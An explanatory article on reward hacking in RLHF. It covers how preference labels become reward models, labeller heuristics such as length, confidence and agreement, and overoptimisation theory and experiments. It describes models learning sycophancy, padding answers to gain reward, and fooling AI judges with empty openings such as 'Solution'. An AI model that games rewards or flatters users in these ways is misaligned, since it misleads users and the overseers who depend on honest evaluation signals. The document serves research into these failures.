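# Reward hacking from shallow labelling heuristics, and three remedies: process-based rewards, adversarial relabelling and held-out human evaluation

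## What is reward hacking, and how do human labels become a reward?

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system raises the score it is trained on without improving what its developers want, or while making that worse. Developers may want correct or useful answers, for example, but measuring this on every output is usually too expensive, so they train the system on a measurable stand-in. What they want is called the *true reward*, and the stand-in is called the *proxy reward*.

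*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition and illustrated it with a household robot. The owner wants three rooms cleaned and values each at one point, but the robot's score, a proxy for that value, counts only the attic. If the robot cleans only the attic, it scores 1 and gives the owner 1 point of value. If it cleans the bedroom and the kitchen instead, it scores 0 but gives the owner 2. Training for a higher score can therefore replace the more useful behaviour with the less useful one. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom would avoid this problem in this example. However, the paper also proved that if the system can choose at random among its options, no non-trivial proxy can guarantee that a higher score never means less value for the owner.

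For much of what language models do, nobody can write the proxy down as a rule, so developers fit it to people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method from experiments with Atari games in 2017, through its first use on language models in 2019, to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and ChatGPT soon after.

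### From comparisons to a score

After its initial training on web text, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it next on example answers, about 10,000 of them in Lambert's summary of the InstructGPT recipe. The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater judges which is better. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this stage, and its raters ranked four to nine answers to each, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

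*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives two reasons for collecting comparisons instead of marks or expert-written answers. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version to copy. The survey takes an example from PRISM, a public collection of such comparisons. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. The label records only that choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater cared about the name, the full sentence or the polite caveat.

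To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score *r* and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these figures, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score. The formula also treats disagreement among raters as noise around one common score. If half the raters want brevity and half want detail, a single score can only average their preferences.

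The *reward model* is the program that produces the scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For each pair they compute a loss, −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the model's score, and they adjust the model to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.31 when the winner scores one point higher than the loser and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, and the higher loss leads to a larger correction.

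Liu and colleagues describe a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between the winning and losing answers. A feature gets weight if it helps predict which answer wins, whether raters valued that feature or it merely tended to accompany something they valued.

### Training against the score

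The model being trained is now called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it without a person reading it. An algorithm then changes the policy's weights so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more likely and the others less likely. InstructGPT went through this stage with 31,000 prompts.

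The algorithms differ mainly in how they define "better than expected". Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train the early chat models, trains an extra model to predict the score a half-finished answer will get, then compares the actual score with the prediction. It also caps the changes in each round. With a cap of 20%, a token (a word or piece of a word) whose probability has risen from 10% to above 12% isn't pushed any higher in that round.

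Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, doesn't use the extra model. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3, so the update pushes the policy away from the first two answers and more strongly towards the last, while the third has no effect.

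Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This is easy to set up, but it exposes the user to the reward model's errors just as directly, because an answer the reward model overrates only has to appear once among the *n* to be selected.

A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones its raters compared. A policy in pursuit of high scores can drift away from that territory, so RLHF normally subtracts a penalty for distance:

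maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. For each answer the policy writes, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, then average these logarithms. An answer that the policy writes ten times as often as the starting model did contributes log 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1, that answer needs 0.23 of extra reward to offset the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

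The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the movement is an improvement. Learning to check facts and learning to flatter incur the same penalty if they shift the probabilities equally. Lambert therefore treats the penalty as a way to manage *overoptimisation*, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, and regards overoptimisation as unavoidable with a learned reward. He distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model does get higher scores on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what anyone wanted.

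### Three levels of reward

Learning a reward from human preferences involves three separate things: the true reward, the judgement of a real rater with limited time, and the reward model's imitation of that judgement. The rater can misjudge the true reward, and the reward model can then imitate the rater inaccurately.

Take a tenant who pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The correct answer is two months, and it stands in clause 14. Three possible replies might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

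| Reply | True reward | Hurried rater's judgement | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two months, under clause 14." | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four polished paragraphs that end with "one month" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A string of clause numbers with no notice period | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A rater with two minutes per comparison does not open the lease, and picks the polished reply because it looks thorough. The reward model accurately reproduces that wrong label, so its score is also wrong.

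The string of clause numbers gets the top score for a different reason. Replies that cited clauses often won in the training data, so the reward model came to score clause numbers highly, even in a reply that contains nothing else. No rater ever endorsed such a reply, and even the hurried rater would reject it at a glance. Best-of-n sampling over these three replies would still select it as the one to send to the tenant.

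Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward. The example splits that gap in two:

true reward − reward model = (true reward − rater) + (rater − reward model)

The polished reply's whole error of 2 points is in the first bracket, and the clause numbers' whole error of 3 points is in the second. The first kind of error is an *inherited flaw*, which means the rater would make the same mistake. The second comes from a *reward-model flaw*, a mistake the rater would not make. In principle, we can tell them apart by showing the high-scoring output to the original raters under the original conditions and checking whether they like it too.

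Both kinds appear among the cases that Lambert lists. Models have learned to repeat rare tokens that happened to raise the score, an accident of fitting that would fool nobody. They have also learned to give long, confident answers that are no more helpful. Raters may well be partly responsible for this, since length, confidence and agreement with the user are common *labelling heuristics*, quick cues that people use to judge an answer without checking its substance. The two kinds can also combine, if raters slightly favour long answers and the reward model amplifies that preference.

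Which remedy can work depends on the kind of flaw. Adversarial relabelling means searching for outputs that the reward model overrates, labelling them correctly and retraining on them. This works with ordinary raters for the string of clause numbers, because they reject it and their labels add information the reward model lacked. If the same raters relabelled the polished wrong answer in the same hurry, they would approve it again, and the new label would reinforce the mistake. A bigger reward model, or ten times as many labels of the same quality, would only make the reward match the hurried raters' judgements more closely.

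Fixing a flaw that a reward model inherited from its labels requires better human judgement. Raters may need more time, expert knowledge, or access to the source document, such as the lease. It may also help to split the work into pieces small enough to check, which is one hope behind rewarding the steps of a solution. Held-out human evaluation uses judgements that developers use neither for training nor for choosing between versions of a model. Ordinary raters can expose a flaw that arose in the reward model itself, but they will miss an inherited one unless they know or check more than the people who supplied the labels.

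### Where learned rewards remain in use

Since late 2024 developers have moved much of the training for mathematics and code to automatic checks. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it earns a reward of 1 if a program finds 77 in the answer box and 0 if it does not. For code, the program runs tests. Lambert reports that most such set-ups need no reward model and finds models robust to overoptimisation in these domains. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, because a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The check replaces the hurried rater, but it is still a proxy. It gives an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result, whereas a *process reward* depends on the quality of the steps that led to it.

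Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, names summarising and writing poetry as typical tasks for RLHF. Lambert adds an explanation of opportunity cost, which someone has to judge for clarity and completeness as well as accuracy, and a request for help from someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm one may contain the same advice, and no program can compute which serves the person better. Advice, counselling and writing therefore still depend on learned preferences, and developers often train one model on both kinds of signal. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general requests.

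A language model can also act as the rater. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one by a strong language model costs less than a cent. Some developers also have a language model grade each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that one prompt. Lambert describes human labels as noisier, and AI labels as more consistent but prone to bias, since the judge may systematically favour long answers or its own style. A policy trained on AI labels can learn the judge's mistakes, just as it can learn a human rater's.

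A wrong reward is also hardest to notice in open-ended advice, because a bad answer can please the person who receives it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When one user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert writes that preference data can reinforce this kind of behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to being accurate.

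## Which shortcuts do people take when they label?

Checking an answer usually takes much longer than reading it, and raters work quickly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, 2023) asked crowdworkers to look for several kinds of error in pairs of model answers and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The job paid £0.60 a pair, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That leaves little time to check two how-to guides or news summaries line by line.

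A rater in this position relies on labelling heuristics. Psychologists describe this with the *lens model*, in which people cannot observe a quality such as accuracy directly, so they infer it from visible cues that accompany it with varying reliability. A programmer who runs a few simple tests on a piece of code without reading it does much the same. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the model to ratings of chatbots. The best-studied cues for chatbot answers are a confident tone, agreement with the user, length and formatting.

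### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues first had one group of crowdworkers mark the errors in 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group score the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source text lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other less about factual errors than about refusals, which are easy to spot.

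The researchers then varied the tone. They added a hidden instruction to the prompt that told the model to answer either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers marked the errors in the results, and the three authors carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

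| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found factual errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported them less than a third as often. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the authors checked only about 60 answers per instruction and concede that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, the crowdworkers seem to have trusted a confident tone, which was a poor guide to accuracy here.

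Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though this could mean either that confidence raises the score or that good answers sound confident. Cautious answers scored worst, but the instruction to be cautious also made the models refuse far more often (24% of the time, against 3.5% without it). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that confidence makes raters miss errors than that confidence alone makes them prefer an answer. The models date from 2023 and made more elementary mistakes than current ones do, but current models aren't obviously easier to rate, since rarer and subtler errors are harder to find.

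### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear, such as endorsing a mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether human labels encourage it, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to an answer being preferred.

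No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when agreeing with the user conflicts with telling the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. In one prompt, the user says that the Sun looks yellow from space. The sycophantic reply agrees and explains that the Sun looks white in photographs because NASA's cameras have special filters. To make such replies convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

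The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 chatbot, usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake over sycophantic replies. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. When the correction gave no reasons (one read "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), it chose the sycophantic reply 95% of the time, but that figure overstates the problem because such corrections are of little use.

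Five crowdworkers judged each pair, seeing only the false reply and the explained correction, with no access to the internet. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so the false reply could not flatter them. When they chose it, they had probably found it convincing. The experiment measures how well people resist a persuasive falsehood, and may not show much about how they respond to praise or to agreement with their own opinions.

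The regression has a different weakness, which is that it counted any match with the user's beliefs, even when the user was right and agreeing was no fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three collections of human preferences. An AI grader, which matched the human majority in about 92% of test cases, judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer minus the percentage won by the less agreeable one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

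| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement is much weaker when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter than when the user is right about a fact. Much of the sycophancy they found may therefore have been raters rewarding correct answers. Chatbot Arena shows the reverse, with the strongest preference for agreement where the user most needs correcting. Its voters are members of the public judging answers to their own questions, so they may be defending their own side of a quarrel. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only played the part of a user, and Community Alignment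 recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these arrangements lead raters to see their task differently. Whether human labels favour flattery seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they think they are judging.

### Length and formatting

Participants in PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, said how much various qualities mattered to them before they rated any answers. On average, they rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100. Chen and colleagues compared these statements with 29,347 ratings that the participants later gave to answers on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared only answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one.

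Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest association with the rating. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 extra points, and the same increase in lists and headings with 1.9. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" went with 2.1 fewer points, while words of caution made almost no difference. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much information an answer contains, had almost no association with that perception.

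Some of the length effect probably reflects other differences between the models. When participants compared two answers from the same model later in each conversation, the association fell to 1.8 points. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, reports that raters leaned towards the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and towards the shorter one when it was very large.

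In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, which is barely a preference. These counts don't control for content, and a writer with more to say may also be more likely to use a list.

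### Labels without a settled preference

Some labels may not express an opinion at all, not even one formed from a poor cue. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have answered despite having no stable view.

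Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum. A *non-attitude* is an answer with no preference behind it, so it gives a developer no information about what people value. *Constructed preferences*, in the middle, are ones people form on the spot from whatever stands out. They carry some information but may change with the wording or the setting. *Genuine preferences* are fairly stable and carry the most information. The researchers separately classify mistakes, such as misreading the task, as measurement artefacts.

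To place a label on this spectrum, a developer can check whether it stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter. The developer can show the same rater the same item on another day, a reworded version of it, or the two answers in the opposite order, and can also check whether the rater takes a similar position on related items. These checks don't detect differences in interpretation. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "supportive", both will look consistent.

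In PRISM, the authors found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical prompt and answer differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant rated the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The authors selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not apply to PRISM as a whole. Participants also scored up to four answers side by side, so the same greeting might look better or worse depending on the others.

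In a second collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The more consistent half of the raters judged the requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If the inconsistency were only noise, removing the least consistent raters would leave the average roughly unchanged. In the small panels typical of RLHF, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters can therefore matter a lot, but this doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better, because someone who rates almost everything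 near 100 will look consistent whether or not they have read carefully. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Why more labels do not remove a shared bias

Random errors point in different directions and tend to cancel out, while a shared bias pushes every rater the same way. Suppose two groups compare replies to the tenant who asked about her notice period. Raters in the first group open the lease but are careless, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the correct reply. Raters in the second group don't open it, and the polished wrong reply attracts them, so each has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. If everyone judges independently, the majority is right this often:

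| Raters per comparison | Careless group | Group drawn to polish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding raters makes the first group more reliable but the second more consistently wrong. The same happens when a reward model learns from individual choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41, so with enough labels from the second group, the reward model will score the wrong reply above the correct one by that amount.

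In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers' errors mostly cancelled, evidently because they were not all in the same direction. Practising lawyers compared documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. A single judgement agreed with the intended order only 66.9% of the time, but each of the 30 tasks had about 50 judgements, and the rankings built from them had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order.

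Developers can't tell from agreement alone whether labels are accurate, since raters who share a bias also agree. They need an independent check, such as the one Hosking and colleagues made in their study by searching for errors themselves. A second pool of raters can also help if it doesn't share the first pool's habits. For example, comparing Chatbot Arena's labels on invalid moral claims with Community Alignment's would show that at least one set was flawed.

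### Cues that sway AI judges

Language models that label responses can be misled by cues that would not mislead a person. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges a question, the correct answer and a response containing only an empty opening, such as the word "Solution", and asked whether the response matched the answer. On questions from a range of subjects, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B each accepted "Solution" as correct about 69% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 22% of the time. Some judges also accepted a colon or a blank space.

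The strongest models in the test did much better. OpenAI's o1 accepted "Solution" 1.6% of the time and Claude 4 0.9%, and newer judges may well be harder to fool this way. But o1 still accepted "Thought process:" 11% of the time on another set of questions. Taking a majority vote of a judge's verdicts did not reliably help, because a model that has learned to associate such openings with correct solutions has the same bias in every vote, as do raters who favour polished answers.

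AI judges can also give too much weight to cues that affect people only slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them more sycophantic while trying to keep everything else the same. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. In the Cheems data, GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever answer came later, but the human raters did not.

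### When a surface cue is good evidence

A preference for longer or more confident answers is not necessarily a mistake. Half of the PRISM answers had 57 words or fewer, so a longer one often had room for a reason or an example that the shorter one lacked. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to correct for length, accepts that people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked at least once for shorter ones. Those who tended to ask for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings. Length therefore seems to have been part of what many participants wanted.

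Raters can also miss a useful cue. Hosking and colleagues had some models answer in simple language and others in complex, technical language. They counted factual errors in 25% of the simple answers and 19% of the complex ones. Crowdworkers found errors in only about 5% and 4%, so they noticed almost no difference. In that sample, trusting technical language a little more would have been reasonable.

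Length and confidence can be evidence of quality, so a reward model that ignored them would lose useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower goal for length, that a longer answer should earn no extra reward when correctness is the same. This is easy to test in mathematics, because a researcher can expand or compress a solution without changing its result. If a reward model scores a long wrong solution higher than a short correct one, it is giving length more weight than correctness.

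How well a cue works also depends on the answers being compared. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges that compare answers to questions about images. In one standard test set, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. These results are close to the 68% and 50% that a judge would score by always picking the more informative answer without looking at the image. The judges' good results on the original set depended on how often the more informative answer was correct, and a policy that learns to sound informative without being correct would change that proportion.

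## How does a small bias in the labels come to dominate what a model does?

A slight preference for long answers does little harm while raters are choosing between two existing answers, since most of those are of ordinary length. But training changes which answers the model writes, and it keeps pushing them to be longer. A short derivation shows how large this effect can become.

### From scores to probabilities

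RLHF normally maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the policy could give any probability to any answer, the best solution would be

π*(answer) = start(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can rewrite the objective for any policy π in terms of π*:

average r − β × KL(π ‖ start) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

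The first term on the right is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by the exponential of its score divided by β. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one scores half a point more because it is longer. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by 1.6. The same rater bias gives a factor of 7.4 with β at 0.25 and 148 with β at 0.1.

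### A worked example

Let *q* be an answer's quality and *s* a surface feature such as length. Under the starting policy, both follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), and they are independent, so longer answers are no better than shorter ones. The raters reward length anyway, and the reward model copies them exactly:

proxy reward = q + 0.5s

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these weights describe raters with a modest bias toward longer answers. Raters pick the better of two answers 73% of the time when the answers differ by one standard deviation in quality alone, and the longer one 62% of the time when they differ by one standard deviation in length alone.

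The developers want good answers of ordinary length:

true reward = q − 0.5s²

An answer half a standard deviation longer than average loses only 0.125 points, but one that is four standard deviations longer loses 8.

L stands for 1/β, so a larger L means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. The starting density of q is proportional to exp(−q²/2). Multiplying it by exp(Lq) gives a curve proportional to exp(−(q − L)²/2), which is the same bell shape centred on L. Average quality therefore rises to L, and by the same argument average length rises to 0.5L.

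The average of s² is its variance plus the square of its mean, or 1 + 0.25L². The true reward therefore changes by L − 0.125L². The KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in the means, or 0.625L².

| L | Average quality | Average length | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
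| 6 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 62.5 |

The true reward peaks at L = 4, and by L = 8 the gain is gone. The proxy reward rises at a constant rate throughout, so it doesn't reflect this decline. Length never shifts more than half as far as quality, but it comes to dominate because the harm from length grows with the square of its shift, while the benefit from quality grows only in proportion to its shift.

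The largest gain depends strongly on the size of the bias. If the weight on length is *w*, the largest gain is 1/(2w²). Halving the weight from 0.5 to 0.25, so that raters pick the longer answer 56% of the time, raises the largest gain from 2 to 8.

The example is heavily simplified. It lets quality rise without limit, but a real model cannot write answers eight standard deviations better than its usual ones. Real training also only approximates the ideal policy. The downturn depends on the squared penalty for length. If the penalty were instead a constant half point per standard deviation, the true reward would rise by 0.75L indefinitely. Length and quality are also rarely independent, and real reward models make mistakes that their raters would not.

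### Which features grow

The result does not depend on normal distributions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training to the ideal policy changes the average of any feature by the feature's covariance with exp(r/β) under the starting policy, divided by Z. When optimisation is weak, this change is roughly L times the feature's covariance with the reward. Training therefore increases a feature if answers with more of it tend to score higher, whatever the reason.

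Their main case is agreement with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, the change in agreement is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, so training has little effect on a model that almost never endorses the false belief. Under strong optimisation, however, a few flattering answers with extreme scores can make agreement grow even if corrections score higher on average, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores.

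Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when their average log-odds of beating corrections are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer has a 55% chance of winning in nine pairs and a 5% chance in the tenth. The first nine pairs add 1.8 to the total log-odds and the tenth subtracts 2.9, so corrections get the higher average reward.

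To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* sampling amplified the reward model's existing tendency, making sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

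They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. This would fit the strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions.

### The rise and fall in experiments

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 generation. The researchers needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy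 against each small model and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one formula for each method:

best-of-*n*: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant *a* describes the early rise and *b* the later decline. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. In the worked example, the gain in true reward, d × (1.26 − 0.2d), has the same form, but this is weak evidence for the example because its squared term was an assumption.

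Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Making the policy five times larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. The larger policy started from a better score and gained less from optimisation.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length at which more text helps. Random errors in the reward model do not explain the decline. Gao and colleagues showed that if the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every point gained on the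 proxy is also gained on the gold score, which therefore keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues' experiment treated the gold model as correct by definition, so it measured only flaws in the reward model. They say that this set-up leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. The only flaw in the worked example is inherited from the labels, so a larger reward model would not reduce it.

A study from September 2026 partly confirms these results and extends them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained newer open models on its labels. They first proved a limit for an idealised case in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

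gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit first rises with the square root of K, much like the early part of the 2022 curves, then levels off at a value that depends on M. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises that value by only about 37%.

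In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, whereas Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and the pattern also held when a third of the labels were changed at random. However, Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they used best-of-*n* and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. Their results are therefore little evidence about the effects of a bias that all raters share.

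### How much of the improvement was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied response length in ordinary preference data. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

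To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They also trained models on a reward based only on length, which was highest at a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell for shorter or longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
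| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. The estimate that only 2% came from other features is uncertain, because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, but that share was still only 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty. On Stack, more of the gain came from other features, possibly because the answers were already close to the length limit.

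The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. Language models simulated the raters who compared the answers, and they may be biased towards long answers themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Training for length without the KL penalty also worked less well on both datasets. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

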